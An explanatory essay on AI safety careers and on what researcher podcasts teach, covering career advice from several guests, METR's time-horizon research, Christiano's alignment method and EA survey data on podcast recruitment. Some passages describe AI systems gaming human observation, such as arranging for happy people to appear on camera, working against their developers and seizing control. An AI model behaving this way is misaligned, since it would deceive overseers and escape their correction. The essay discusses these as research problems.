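He made an exception for people learning to program. If the point of an exercise is the experience, they should write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor. Amodei's old test of implementing papers still shows whether someone enjoys the work, as long as they do it themselves, but a finished implementation is much weaker evidence to an employer if a coding agent could have produced it.

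Nanda expected engineering skill to keep its value for longer if it involves working in a huge codebase with hundreds of contributors and knowing when to investigate a problem in depth. He also said this skill is hard to learn outside technology companies with such codebases. He thought language models already performed at roughly a junior level in many fields. His advice therefore suits experienced software engineers better than new graduates, who need a first job to learn a skill that would help them get hired.

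Nanda said a strong research record can make up for missing engineering experience. He also advised beginners to contact researchers, ideally the first author of a paper or someone who had recently joined a team, because they have more time than the team's leader. A good question about someone's research, or a sensible idea for extending it, can show ability without credentials.

Advice about coding goes out of date quickly. Nanda recorded his interview in July 2025 and Shah recorded his that December. In November 2026, host Luisa Rodriguez devoted an episode to METR's finding that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as it had the year before, a speed-up that 80,000 Hours attributed largely to AI doing the work. This might not trouble Shah, who had argued that even a superhuman coder would be more like a better tool than a new colleague, because coding is less than half of AI research.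 If he is right, people who can decide what to build will stay in demand, though a company may need fewer of them to build it.

### The 2025 change of focus

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but until 2025 it also put a lot of work into helping people work on other problems. Early that year, it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The decision was part of a bet that AI would soon advance a great deal, and the organisation also wanted to work faster and automate more.

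The podcast team set out to hire more hosts and looked into releasing three episodes a week, reacting faster to news and booking more famous guests. By early June 2026, Play Podcasts listed 26 episodes for the year. The show released 45 interviews in all of 2024, but the comparison is rough because some of the 2026 episodes are short videos of a host talking alone. Another eight episodes came out between 5 and 24 November 2026, including one that combined three recorded lectures by Paul Christiano on the risk of an AI takeover and a video by Wiblin on what Congress could do about AI.

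The show did not offer more career advice after narrowing its subject. Wiblin mentioned careers when introducing the Leike episode, but the show's current Apple Podcasts description mentions only important conversations about AI. Wiblin told Nanda that the show had focused less on career and life advice over the years, partly because he worried that what helps one listener might harm another.

Much of the advice is now easy to find for people who want it. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours promoted a separate feed of ten episodes on AI, which listeners can also get by email, one a week. The feed ends with Karnofsky's 39 projects and an interview with Benjamin Todd, the organisation's founder, about moving into this kind of work. Rodriguez's METR video also closes with a short chapter on what viewers can do.

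Todd's new edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide came out on 26 May 2026, and the 80,000 Hours podcast released an hour-long interview with him about the updated advice that day. 80,000 Hours argues that rapid progress in AI makes the remaining hours of a person's career matter more than ever, in *What it's really like to run AGI safety at Google DeepMind*, a podcast page that also lists the Todd interview. Also on 26 May, Todd talked for 102 minutes about choosing a career in AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026). That show's audience of founders and technologists might never have chosen a podcast about doing good.

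The change also affects listeners who act on an episode. 80,000 Hours now highlights AGI-related roles on its job board and spends somewhat less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare, where it relies more on outside evaluators. Its advisers have begun approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of only waiting for applications. This probably helps listeners who want to do technical safety work, but those who came for the global health episodes will get less help.

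### Whether to work for the companies

The podcast has given a lot of airtime to people who recommend jobs on AI companies' safety teams, several of whom have such jobs themselves. Shah told 80,000 Hours that these teams probably have the most influence on what is done technically to make AI systems safe. Karnofsky argued that only a company competing at the frontier can reduce risk in some ways, although he thought outside groups could have just as much impact.

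Nanda's practical reasons were that a company's own safety team can work directly with its models, knows how often a monitoring system can interrupt harmless users before managers reject it, and can write the code for a safety measure instead of asking busy engineers to do so. He had once assumed that someone at a large company would already be working on any idea worth doing, but he found that many useful safety measures would not happen, or would take a very long time, unless the safety team pushed them through.

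Critics object that when a company such as Anthropic stays at the frontier, it encourages its competitors to race, which could cancel out the good its safety researchers do. According to ivy.fm, Karnofsky believes these critics seriously misunderstand the strategic situation.

Nanda's view of safety research makes the objection harder to avoid. He thinks safety work that doesn't make models any more capable is probably bad safety work, because a model that reliably does what people want is also a better product. Leike said something similar in 2018, when he told listeners that worries about contributing to AI capabilities were overblown.

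Wiblin asked Nanda whether a company would pay for such work anyway. Nanda replied that it would, but late and in a hurry, and that it would probably try adding more training examples, which he did not expect to work for problems like deception. This answers Wiblin well but doesn't address the critics' complaint about the effect of the whole company, because a safety team could choose every project well and still help its employer compete.

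Wiblin also described to Nanda a different doubt, from Beth Barnes, the head of METR. She thought many technical people had joined AI companies hoping to influence major decisions, but lacked the time or political skills to do it. Nanda agreed there was some truth in this. He said that at DeepMind, a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and most of the others help by producing research and code those people can use. He therefore largely concedes the point about influencing strategy, and his case for joining depends on having senior colleagues who are both trusted and worth supporting.

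He was more cautious about companies with little interest in safety. He thought some people could have a big impact there, but many would not. He recommended such jobs to people who can find their way around an organisation, don't mind disagreeing with colleagues about important things, and can keep their own opinions. He considered himself only borderline on the last.

In an episode that 80,000 Hours republished from another podcast in November 2026, Jeremie Harris, who runs the AI policy firm Gladstone AI, said that OpenAI had lost its most safety-minded staff in repeated rounds of departures. 80,000 Hours cautioned that not everyone would remember the history as he does. If he is right, someone who joins a team that has lost those people can't count on the senior support that Nanda considers important.

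People outside the companies can also influence them. When Wiblin asked which external research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they might be working against their developers. Nanda credited Redwood and METR with talking to company researchers throughout a project instead of showing them the results at the end.

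Most of the people in this argument have an interest in its outcome. Shah and Nanda were hiring for teams at the company they recommended, and METR presumably wants some of the same researchers. Karnofsky's interest is the clearest, because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. When his episode first came out, the notes mentioned his financial stake only in the title of a chapter that begins 3 hours and 39 minutes in, long after the 10-minute chapter on why people should work at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours explained the stake in the notes when it re-released the episode a year later. These guests know things about the companies that outsiders don't, so their advice is worth hearing, but a listener considering a job would also do well to ask someone who has left.

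### Whether to start at once

In 2018, Leike thought people were often in too much of a hurry. He told Wiblin and Harris's listeners to move from ordinary machine learning to safety once they felt confident in their skills, perhaps late in a doctorate or after it. He didn't regard the years before the switch as wasted, because he saw the two fields as using the same tools.

Nanda's advice to people who wanted to help but felt intimidated was to "just do it now". When he was deciding, around the time of the language model GPT-3, it wasn't obvious that the problem was real or that there was useful work to do. He thought both questions had since been settled, and that newcomers had better training programmes and many more jobs.

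The disagreement depends partly on how soon AI will be able to do the research itself. Someone who starts an American doctorate in autumn 2027 and takes five or six years will finish in 2032 or 2033. In December 2025, Shah guessed that AI systems on a par with human AI researchers might be a decade away, which would leave the new graduate two or three years of work before such systems arrive. In the lectures 80,000 Hours released in November 2026, Christiano expected AI to automate AI research and make progress much faster in 2027 and 2028. On his view, most of the important decisions could come before the student finishes the second year.

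Nanda won't give his own forecast in public because he thinks people give too much weight to prominent researchers' guesses about subjects outside their expertise. He would like the field to put a lot of effort into work that would help if AGI arrived soon, and some into projects that take five years or more to produce results. That would mean some people should still do doctorates, but a particular student can't tell from this whether to be one of them.

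His own start was also more careful than his advice sounds. He had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street and wasn't sure he wanted to do safety research, so he took a gap year to try it, reasoning that he could stop if it was terrible. He didn't enjoy any of the three internships very much, but they convinced him he could do useful work. For a student, starting now could mean a similar trial, which is compatible with most of Leike's advice.

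An experienced software engineer has less reason to wait. Nanda relayed a request from a colleague, Vikrant Varma, for fast engineers who could work in complicated codebases, even if they knew almost nothing about machine learning. Varma especially wanted people already at Google. Leike's warning about neglecting skills hardly applies to such engineers, because they already have the skills the team is short of.

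Podcast hosts can't tell which kind of listener they are advising. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of advice from 16 guests, includes both a clip of Karnofsky on "just kicking ass at whatever" and almost 20 minutes from Michael Webb on planning a career while AI advances quickly. When Wiblin raised this problem, Nanda said that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. An impatient student may therefore remember "just do it now" from Nanda's interview, while a cautious one may remember that doctorates can be useful.

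## How researcher interviews convey open problems and research taste

Someone who has learned to code and read papers still has to decide what to work on. *Research taste* is the ability to judge which problems to pursue, which methods to use and when to stop, before the results are in. It applies to choices that shape several years of work and to small ones, such as whether to spend another week on an odd graph. People with good taste are still often wrong, but they waste less time on questions that turn out to be hopeless, dull or already answered.

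Research taste depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to write down. An interviewer can draw out what a researcher could explain but never had a reason to write. A podcast can't convey what the researcher is unable to put into words, and a newcomer probably has to learn that by working with them.

### What papers leave out

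Authors write a paper to present a finding and the evidence for it. They usually arrange the material to make the argument as clear as possible, and this order may be nothing like the order in which they did the work. They cut most failed attempts because these rarely support the finding. They explain why the problem matters, but a reason that will satisfy reviewers may not be the one that made somebody start. Doubts are even harder to publish when a paper has many authors, since all of them have to agree to the limitations section.

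These omissions suit most readers, who want to know what the authors found. But they can lead a newcomer looking for a project to spend months on an idea that other groups have quietly dropped.

An interviewer can simply ask about the missing parts:

- Why did you choose this problem and not a similar one?
- What did you try that failed, or nearly failed?
- What result would change your mind?
- What could a newcomer try next?

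Filan asks versions of most of these questions on AXRP. He also proposes his own methods and lets the guest object. This can reveal more than a direct question because the guest has to use their judgement on the spot.

### A paper and one of its authors

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a single measure for comparing AI models released years apart. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a second or two to many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had each model attempt them about eight times. They then estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, which they called its 50% time horizon. This rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven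 months.

In AXRP episode 47 (2026), Filan discussed this work for an hour and three-quarters with David Rein of METR, one of the paper's 26 authors, though not the lead. They recorded the conversation in late September 2025, and Filan released it in January.

The paper's main result is that horizons double every seven months, but the project began with a faster estimate. About 48 minutes into the interview, Rein recalled that Ben West made the first version of the graph in December 2024, using models from roughly that year, and that it showed horizons doubling every four months. The team then added older models to see whether the trend held further back. Kwa and colleagues report that progress may have sped up since 2024, but they have little confidence in the recent trend because it rests on only seven frontier models. Rein agreed that fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points was "pretty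 sketchy", but he guessed, with very low confidence, that horizons were now doubling every four months.

Starting from the two-hour horizon that Rein gave for September 2025, a four-month doubling time leads to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in late 2027, while a seven-month doubling time leads to it in mid-2029. Listeners hear which trend Rein, one of the authors, would bet on, and they can check how the bet is going. Rein expected horizons of about four hours by the end of 2025. When the episode came out, its description listed a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

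Filan also asked why METR measured difficulty by time. At 32 minutes, he listed other possible measures, including people's ratings out of ten, the years of education a task needs and the share of people who succeed at it. Rein said METR had looked at some alternatives, but of trying everything he said, "we definitely haven't done that".

Rein preferred time because he was puzzled that models could answer olympiad mathematics questions that defeat almost everyone, yet often failed at things only slightly harder than booking a flight. He expected ratings and success rates to reflect mostly how much expertise a task needs, which existing benchmarks already covered, and he wanted something closer to the number of actions a task takes. Kwa and colleagues justify the measure mainly on the grounds that other benchmarks are often artificial and soon become too easy. Both explanations are reasonable,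 but Rein's gives a newcomer a better idea of how to look for a new measure, by finding something the current ones get wrong and asking what would capture it.

#### Judging ideas on the spot

Rein's reactions to Filan's suggestions are perhaps the best evidence of taste in the episode. At 1 hour 9 minutes, Filan wondered whether METR's tasks covered enough skills, and proposed setting aside a fifth of them to see whether results on the rest predicted results on that fifth. Rein replied that the tasks set aside would have to differ systematically from the others. If the fifth were chosen at random, a good prediction would show only that METR's tasks resemble one another.

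Later Filan suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the cost of hiring someone to do it. Rein thought this could be reasonable, and METR had tried something like it, but he saw a likely problem. Before calculators, people had to be paid to multiply ten-digit numbers by hand, so anyone judging by price would have expected machines to struggle with it for a long time. A good supervisor responds to a student's ideas similarly, and papers seldom show this kind of exchange.

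Rein was also open about having been wrong. He had been "extremely skeptical" of plotting progress against calendar time, because he expected progress to depend on arbitrary decisions, such as which companies the head of Nvidia happened to like. The regularity of the trend changed his mind and made him more interested in economics.

Rein had treated a time horizon of a week or a few weeks as a rough threshold for when AI might greatly speed up AI research. Then METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed open-source developers down by about 20% on average, and the developers badly misjudged how much the tools were helping. Rein didn't think this contradicted the time horizon results as much as it might seem to, but it made him less sure what a long horizon would mean in practice, since people might turn out to be bad at specifying tasks for AI, or automatic scoring might overstate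 the models' abilities.

#### Unfinished work

Rein's preferred alternative, counting the actions a task needs, had stalled. METR had done some analysis but hadn't learned much, and he had become more pessimistic, though he thought there was a decent chance he would try again. Listeners considering the same idea learn that people with good data found it hard.

He also described some current work less glamorous than the graph. For a couple of weeks he had been labelling dozens of models' attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems. He wanted to know how often its automatic tests reject working code or pass code that breaks something else.

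Filan asked Rein what people outside METR could do. Rein suggested adding benchmarks to Inspect, an open-source testing platform developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute. He also wanted people to apply time horizons to more kinds of task, as Sean Peters had done for cybersecurity, and to work out what else explains models' successes and failures. A competent programmer could start on any of these, and the work on Inspect needs engineering experience more than research experience.

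#### What the interview leaves out

Kwa and colleagues are franker than most authors, so a careful reader of their paper would already know some of what Rein said in the interview. For example, both he and the paper mention that METR's payments gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks early. The paper also includes several results that never came up in the interview.

| Result in the paper | Why it matters for follow-up work |
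| --- | --- |
| The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. | The true figure could be five and a half months or nearly eight. |
| Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%. | A model with a two-hour horizon is fairly reliable only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. |
| On a few of METR's own coding problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. | A horizon depends heavily on whose time counts. |
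| By the same method, the people METR timed had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to 8. | Comparing a model's horizon directly with a person's is misleading. |
| Repeating a failed action explained 12 of the 31 GPT-4 failures examined, but only 2 of 32 for the later model o1. | Newer models recover from mistakes better, though half of o1's failures came from giving up early. |

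The interview better explains how METR came to its question and where it is stuck. But someone who relied only on the interview could start a good project while badly misjudging how precise the existing answer is.

### How a research direction gets started

Unlike Rein, who was discussing a finished paper, Paul Christiano had not yet written up the work he discussed when Filan interviewed him in 2021. He had left OpenAI and was working at the Alignment Research Center. He said he had been pretty quiet for six months and expected to publish an account of his plans in early 2022.

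The interview follows his reasoning from a general worry to a narrow technical puzzle. He expected people to hand over most of the world's thinking to AI systems, including running most militaries. If those systems were working at cross purposes to humanity, people might be unable to take back control. He guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

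He then considered how such a system could arise. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its performance. This process might produce a system that knows a great deal about the world and uses that knowledge for a purpose nobody intended. Christiano wanted to remove that purpose while preserving the knowledge.

He could see how this might work in an easy case. Suppose a system starts with facts written in a language people understand, and works out new facts from them one at a time. A person who has seen all the earlier facts can judge whether the next one follows. Developers could then reward the system for reporting accurate facts, and people could use its reports to decide what to do.

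The difficult case is a system that doesn't think in human terms. It might represent the world as atoms bouncing around, while people care about cats, dogs and each other. Developers could train it to answer questions about cats, but it might instead learn to predict when a person looking through a camera would say there was a cat. If they asked it for a future in which everyone is happy, it could arrange for happy people to appear on camera, whatever was happening elsewhere.

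#### Solutions that didn't work

Christiano described several attempts to solve this. One was to look for a translation between the system's concepts and human ones, preferring translations that were simple or quick to compute. Another was to check the system's answers against each other. If it reports a bark, for example, it should usually report a dog as well. He thought neither was good enough, because a system that only predicts what people would say could presumably pass both tests.

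By the time of the interview, he was mostly working on objectives that depend on why the answers agree. A link between barks and dogs is more reassuring if it comes from something very simple inside the network than if it comes from an elaborate coincidence in the data. He said of the versions he had described so far that "none of these quite work".

He had also changed his mind about an earlier approach of breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people to do. He had come to think this leaves out things a network learns from data. For example, nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into simpler ones, because somebody has to go and look. One possible fix was to use gradient descent to produce a reference manual for people, but he thought text could not hold everything a network with a billion parameters has learned.

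A newcomer could learn from this list of failures which obvious ideas Christiano had already considered and what he thought was wrong with them, even though he did not yet have a result that would justify a paper.

#### Turning a worry into a routine

Christiano told Filan that he had mostly written code until a year earlier, and "now I just stare at whiteboards". When Filan later asked for more detail, Christiano described his method fairly precisely.

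Christiano starts by inventing a case in which an AI would try to kill everyone even though its developers had used every existing technique. He strips the case down to the few features that matter. He then writes simple code that the network might be running, describes its world, and makes an assumption about what gradient descent tends to find. Next, he looks for a training objective that would produce something harmless in that case. He had spent the previous three months on a single case. When he solves one, he checks whether the same algorithm handles all the earlier cases, and then invents another. The cases can be far-fetched, because he hopes to end up with an algorithm for which no such failure story works.

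Even in this description, he didn't explain, and perhaps couldn't explain, how he recognises an objective worth several weeks of thought.

One of his rules is easier to copy. To work on part of a problem, he likes to assume something about the world in which the AI will operate, such as that no single decision can do much harm. He is wary of assuming that part of the algorithm will work, for example that the AI will adopt whatever goal its training rewards. He compared this to helping yourself to a magical ingredient, because a researcher who does it will drift towards designs that rely mostly on that ingredient. Students could check their own project proposals against this rule.

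Filan also asked about researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think the field should first understand basic questions such as what an agent is. Christiano prefers to work on a concrete problem and, when he runs into such a question, read what others have written about it before carrying on. He finds it much harder to make progress when he can't say what he is trying to find out. He thought this approach had generally worked well in computer science, his own field, but admitted that he was only guessing about sciences that depend more on observing nature. His taste therefore came partly from his training, and a biologist might reasonably have a different one.

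#### When to stop

Christiano expected to know by around the end of 2022 if his theoretical work wasn't making progress, and he could then wind it down. He thought there was about a 50-50 chance of finding an algorithm that makes something like deep learning safe. He also thought that existing techniques might be enough if a competent team applied them well, in which case he should probably help apply them instead of inventing new ones.

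He suggested that others work on interpretability, which might reveal that an AI knows more than it is reporting. He also wanted experiments in which people train an AI to answer questions outside their expertise, and experts then check the answers. He was less worried about getting AI to learn from small amounts of data, since he expected that to become easier as AI improved. A newcomer could also ask whether a problem would go away without anybody working on it for the sake of safety.

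Christiano's advice is harder to check than Rein's. Anyone with METR's data can refit the curves, but Christiano's cases are arguments about systems that didn't exist. He acknowledged that people both more and less worried than he was expected his method to keep returning to the same problems until he gave up. A listener who admires his reasoning could easily adopt his conclusions too. Anyone who finds the episode now also has to look elsewhere to learn what happened with his deadline.

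### What gets lost in audio

Early in the interview, Rein said METR estimates time horizons "in a particular way that we could get into". They didn't get to the formula's shape until nearly an hour and a half in, when he brought up a rival to it. Kwa and colleagues give it in one line:

Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so a model has a 50% chance at a task as long as its horizon. o3's 50% horizon is 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or 22 minutes, then o3 should have a 20% chance at a task five times as long as its 50% horizon, or about nine hours, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

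*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis Rein credited to the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the rival curve. It assumes that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal error in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The AI's chance of success then halves with every 110 minutes, so o3 would have about a 3% chance of completing the nine-hour task. The two curves agree at 110 minutes but differ greatly on the long tasks that matter most for forecasts.

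Rein and Filan discussed this disagreement sensibly in about a minute. Rein said METR's curve fitted better, but he didn't know how much this should count against a simpler model. A listener could follow the discussion without realising that one prediction was about seven times the other, which takes a few minutes to work out on paper.

Listeners also can't see the figures being discussed. At 42 minutes, Filan asked about a grid in the paper's appendix showing which models succeed at the same tasks. Models from GPT-4 onwards resembled each other far more than the earlier ones did. Rein didn't know why, but suspected it might be due to how METR had run the older models. A listener would have needed the paper to find some support for this. GPT-2 could not run in METR's usual software, so the researchers gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks.

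People also misremember things when they talk. Rein got the file names wrong in his example of an easy task, and Filan corrected him. Rein also said that METR's hardest tasks took people up to about 10 hours, whereas Kwa and colleagues say up to 30. These are small errors, but a listener has no way of noticing the ones the host misses.

Another risk is that listeners can mistake a fluent explanation for understanding. Filan spent about six minutes of the Rein interview on the history of thermometers, drawn from the book *Inventing Temperature*. A scientist who removed air bubbles and rough surfaces to study pure boiling found that water could go far above 100 degrees without boiling. But steam stays at a consistent temperature because ordinary air is full of dust. Filan suggested that AI progress may also be predictable because it combines so many messy things. Rein loved the idea, but neither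 of them proposed a way to test it. Filan, who had read most of one chapter, added, "Or maybe I just read a book and I liked it". A listener might well remember the analogy but forget that he offered it lightly.

Listeners also get no feedback on their own choices. They hear Rein explain what is wrong with Filan's test, but they haven't had to propose one. The transcripts show what someone could learn from these interviews, but finding out how much listeners do learn would require studying them.

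### From listening to practice

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. Filan publishes full transcripts, which let people search for a term, reread a difficult answer or stop to do a calculation. AXRP (2026) also lists the start time of each topic in the notes to the Rein episode, so someone who only wants the definition of task length can skip to 10:54. Video helps less unless the editor puts the relevant figures on screen. For technical episodes, having the paper open probably helps more than a transcript or video.

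AXRP's archive also lets listeners see how researchers' interests change. According to Filan's list of episodes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Caspar Oesterheld and Beth Barnes have each appeared twice. In her first episode, Barnes discussed debate between AI systems and the reference-manual idea that Christiano later described to Filan. Her second was about AI evaluations. Hearing both can help listeners learn why a researcher might leave a line of work, which, like the reasons for starting one, is hard to learn from papers.

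A listener can get some practice by pausing before the guest answers. When Filan lists ways of measuring difficulty, for example, the listener could choose one, write down why, and compare their reasons with Rein's. The comparison only shows whether the listener agrees with Rein, who might be wrong. But Rein's account suggests that making predictions is worthwhile. He had expected no steady trend over time, and finding one changed which subjects he wanted to study.

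A small project is a better test because its results can contradict anyone's views. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has already led to several such projects. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's graph from its public data, which by then covered 228 tasks, and fits new models to assess how useful time horizons are. Rein had invited outsiders to do something close to this, though nothing indicates that the interview prompted the paper.

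A beginner could also reproduce the graph, then change one decision and predict the effect before running the numbers. A good decision to start with would be whose working time to use as the measure of a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found horizons doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, were too low for the easiest problems. Someone who tries another benchmark will have to make the same choice and will see how much it affects the result.

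But the data won't show whether the project was worth a month's work. A mentor can judge that in the first week, which is one reason to apply to a fellowship such as MATS after listening to an episode. Mentors matter even more for theoretical work like Christiano's, where a beginner may spend months without an experiment that could prove an idea wrong.

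## What surveys say about where entrants came from

An applicant to a fellowship such as MATS may have come across AI safety in an article, a conversation and a podcast before deciding to apply. The largest surveys of such encounters cover how people found effective altruism (EA), which is much broader than technical AI safety. Roughly 7% of respondents say they first heard of EA on a podcast, and about three times as many say podcasts were important in getting them involved.

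These figures are an imperfect guide to how people entered AI safety, because many people joined EA for other reasons. In earlier editions of the main survey, about 60% of longtermists, who give special weight to the long-run future and often worry about AI, had previously prioritized a different cause. Someone could hear a podcast about malaria charities, join EA, and turn to AI years later because of a colleague.

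### First contact with effective altruism

In the *EA Survey 2020*, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism, choosing one answer from a list. Personal contacts were the most common answer (16.3%), followed by 80,000 Hours (12.8%). About 7% chose podcasts.

The newest members were much more likely to have first heard of EA on a podcast. Of the people who got involved in 2020, 15.2% had, nearly as many as had first heard of it through a personal contact (17.1%) or 80,000 Hours (16.5%). The funder Open Philanthropy, which compared these results with its own survey, put the share at only 3% among people who got involved before 2017.

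Part of this difference could come from people leaving. Rethink Priorities found that less engaged respondents were more likely to have come through podcasts, so some early podcast recruits may have left before anyone surveyed them. But the rise from 3% to 15% is large, and much of it could be due to Sam Harris, host of the popular podcast *Making Sense*, who in 2020 interviewed the philosopher Will MacAskill and publicly took a pledge to give to charity.

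Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, which more than 3,500 people took, found that podcasts were among the ways of first hearing about effective altruism that had become more common since the surveys began in 2014. A later count of the shows people named allows an estimate of how many came through podcasts. About 145 respondents named Harris's show, which accounted for 62.6% of podcast mentions. That implies about 230 mentions in all, equal to 6% to 7% of respondents. The estimate is rough because some people didn't name a show.

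In the 2024 edition, 136 people said they first heard of EA on a podcast, including 8.3% of men and 4.4% of women. Podcasts introduced a smaller proportion of the most recent members than of those who joined between 2015 and 2022, so the 2020 figure now looks like a peak. Over the same period, 80,000 Hours kept growing as a source and introduced 24.6% of the most recent members.

The growth of video podcasts can explain at most a small part of the decline. Someone who watches a podcast on YouTube could reasonably call it a video, but only 2% of men and 0.4% of women in the 2024 survey chose videos other than TED talks.

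The 80,000 Hours Podcast causes a larger classification problem. The survey lists 80,000 Hours and podcasts as separate answers, and someone who discovered EA through the show could choose either. The podcast percentages therefore leave out some listeners of the podcast that tries hardest to change people's careers.

### Why Open Philanthropy found fewer podcast listeners

Open Philanthropy surveyed a more select group between September and November 2020. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Most of the 217 respondents were doing or interested in longtermist work. They are probably closer to the people AI safety organisations want to hire than the average EA Survey respondent is, although many worked on other problems.

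Respondents described in their own words how they first learned about EA or related ideas, such as the risk of human extinction. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, read the answers and gave each up to three labels. About 2% of respondents mentioned a podcast, compared with about 7% in the EA Survey that year.

Rose thought the gap was due to timing. Open Philanthropy's advisers had to know people fairly well before recommending them, so the sample contained few recent arrivals. Half of the respondents had first come across the ideas in 2015 or earlier, and Rose thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The 80,000 Hours Podcast only started in 2017, and the large rise in podcast introductions came in 2020. Rose attributed that rise mostly to Harris's show.

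The numbers fit this explanation. Two per cent of 217 is about four people, and with so few, the true share could be from about 0.5% to 5%. That range includes the 3% that the EA Survey found among people who got involved before 2017, but not the 7% it found overall. The figures can be explained without assuming that podcast listeners are less promising than other recruits.

Open Philanthropy mostly invited people who were already doing well, so its survey largely missed anyone who heard a podcast, became interested and gave up. If podcasts tend to attract people who lose interest, a sample of successes would contain few podcast listeners whatever year the survey took place. Repeating the survey now would help to separate this explanation from the effect of the survey's timing, because people who discovered EA in 2020 have had six years to become well known.

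The two surveys also classified podcast interviews differently, though either the guest or the host could reasonably get the credit. Open Philanthropy counted MacAskill's interviews as part of his work, along with his books, and found that the interviews had introduced about half as many respondents as his book *Doing Good Better*. An EA Survey respondent who heard MacAskill on Harris's show would probably have chosen "podcast".

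### Sam Harris and the general shows

Harris's general interview show accounts for most of the people who found EA through podcasts. Rethink Priorities attributed 59% of podcast introductions among people who joined in 2020 to Harris. His share among all respondents to the 2022 survey was 62.6%, even though that count also included people who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours and mentioned its podcast. In 2024 his share was 50.7%. Tim Ferriss's show came second among the named podcasts with 8.8%, followed by Rationally Speaking with 7.4% and Ezra Klein's show with 5.1%.

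This fits with general shows being better at reaching people who would never have searched for the subject. Someone who chooses to listen to AXRP probably already knows what AI safety is, so they would rarely name the show as their first contact with the field, however much it influenced them.

The counts don't measure how many people each kind of podcast recruits per listener. The 145 people who named Harris in 2022 are presumably a tiny fraction of his audience, and a small podcast that recruited a much larger share of its listeners would still barely appear in the results.

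It is also unclear how many of Harris's listeners came because of AI. He has interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, as well as MacAskill and the philosopher Peter Singer. A researcher who read the open answers to one EA Survey found at least one mention of the Singer episode and apparently none of the Yudkowsky episode. This is weak evidence, because many people didn't say which episode they had heard, but it suggests charity may have attracted more of them than AI did.

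Some of the credit for the 2020 increase belongs to people outside the show. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, says it did a lot of work behind the scenes on the episode in which Harris took it. Survey respondents wouldn't have known about this work, so their answers mention only the interview.

In Sleegers and Moss's survey, 86.8% of the respondents who named Harris and gave their gender were men (125 of 144). Eighty-six per cent of those who named Harris identified as white, and their median age was 28. More than half (79 of 145) counted as highly engaged members.

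Other routes brought in a different mix of people. Personal contacts introduced 30.2% of the respondents who did not describe themselves as men, compared with 18.4% of men. An organisation that relied on shows like Harris's for recruits would therefore probably get a large majority of men.

### First contact and later influence

Questions about first contact miss the influence of podcasts on people who are already interested. The best evidence for this comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which asked people where they first heard of EA and also had them choose up to three of the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. For the второй question, 20.6% chose the 80,000 Hours Podcast, compared with 37.1% for the organisation's website and 38.7% for personal contacts. Yet few respondents said they had first heard of EA through that podcast, as Open Philanthropy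 noted.

One in five is high for a single show. But "positive impact" includes donating money and working on any cause, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of respondents changed careers because of the podcast, or that any of them moved into AI safety.

The 2024 survey shows a similar difference for podcasts in general. Podcasts were important to getting involved for 22.4% of men and 18.3% of women, nearly three times the first-contact share for men and about four times that for women. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to call podcasts important (22.8% compared with 16.5%).

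Some people hear a podcast only because they are already applying for something. *Lateral workshop applications* recommends The 80,000 Hours Podcast to workshop applicants as a good place to start learning about AI risk, along with the website LessWrong and scenarios from the AI Futures Project. An applicant who follows this advice might learn most of what they know from the podcast, but would not be counted among the people whose first contact with the field was through it.

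#### When people can choose several answers

Letting people choose several answers raises the figure for each source. In 2024, 59.2% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important to their getting involved, partly because they could also choose a friend, a book and a local group. That figure can't be used for the podcast alone because it covers everything the organisation does, including its website, advising and job board.

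Respondents who chose at least one factor chose 3.73 on average, so the percentages for all factors add up to about 373%. Dividing 59.2 by 373 gives 80,000 Hours about 16% of all choices, and podcasts get between 5% and 6%. By this measure, podcasts are no more important for getting people involved than they are as a first contact. Weighting every choice equally is also arbitrary, since one might be a conversation that changed someone's life and another a newsletter they liked.

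A small survey shows how much the counting method alone can affect the results. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) covers 63 people aged 15 to 18 in the United Kingdom who had accepted places on programmes run by Leaf and had already heard of EA. The organiser classified their written answers twice, first by each person's main source and then by every source they mentioned, however briefly.

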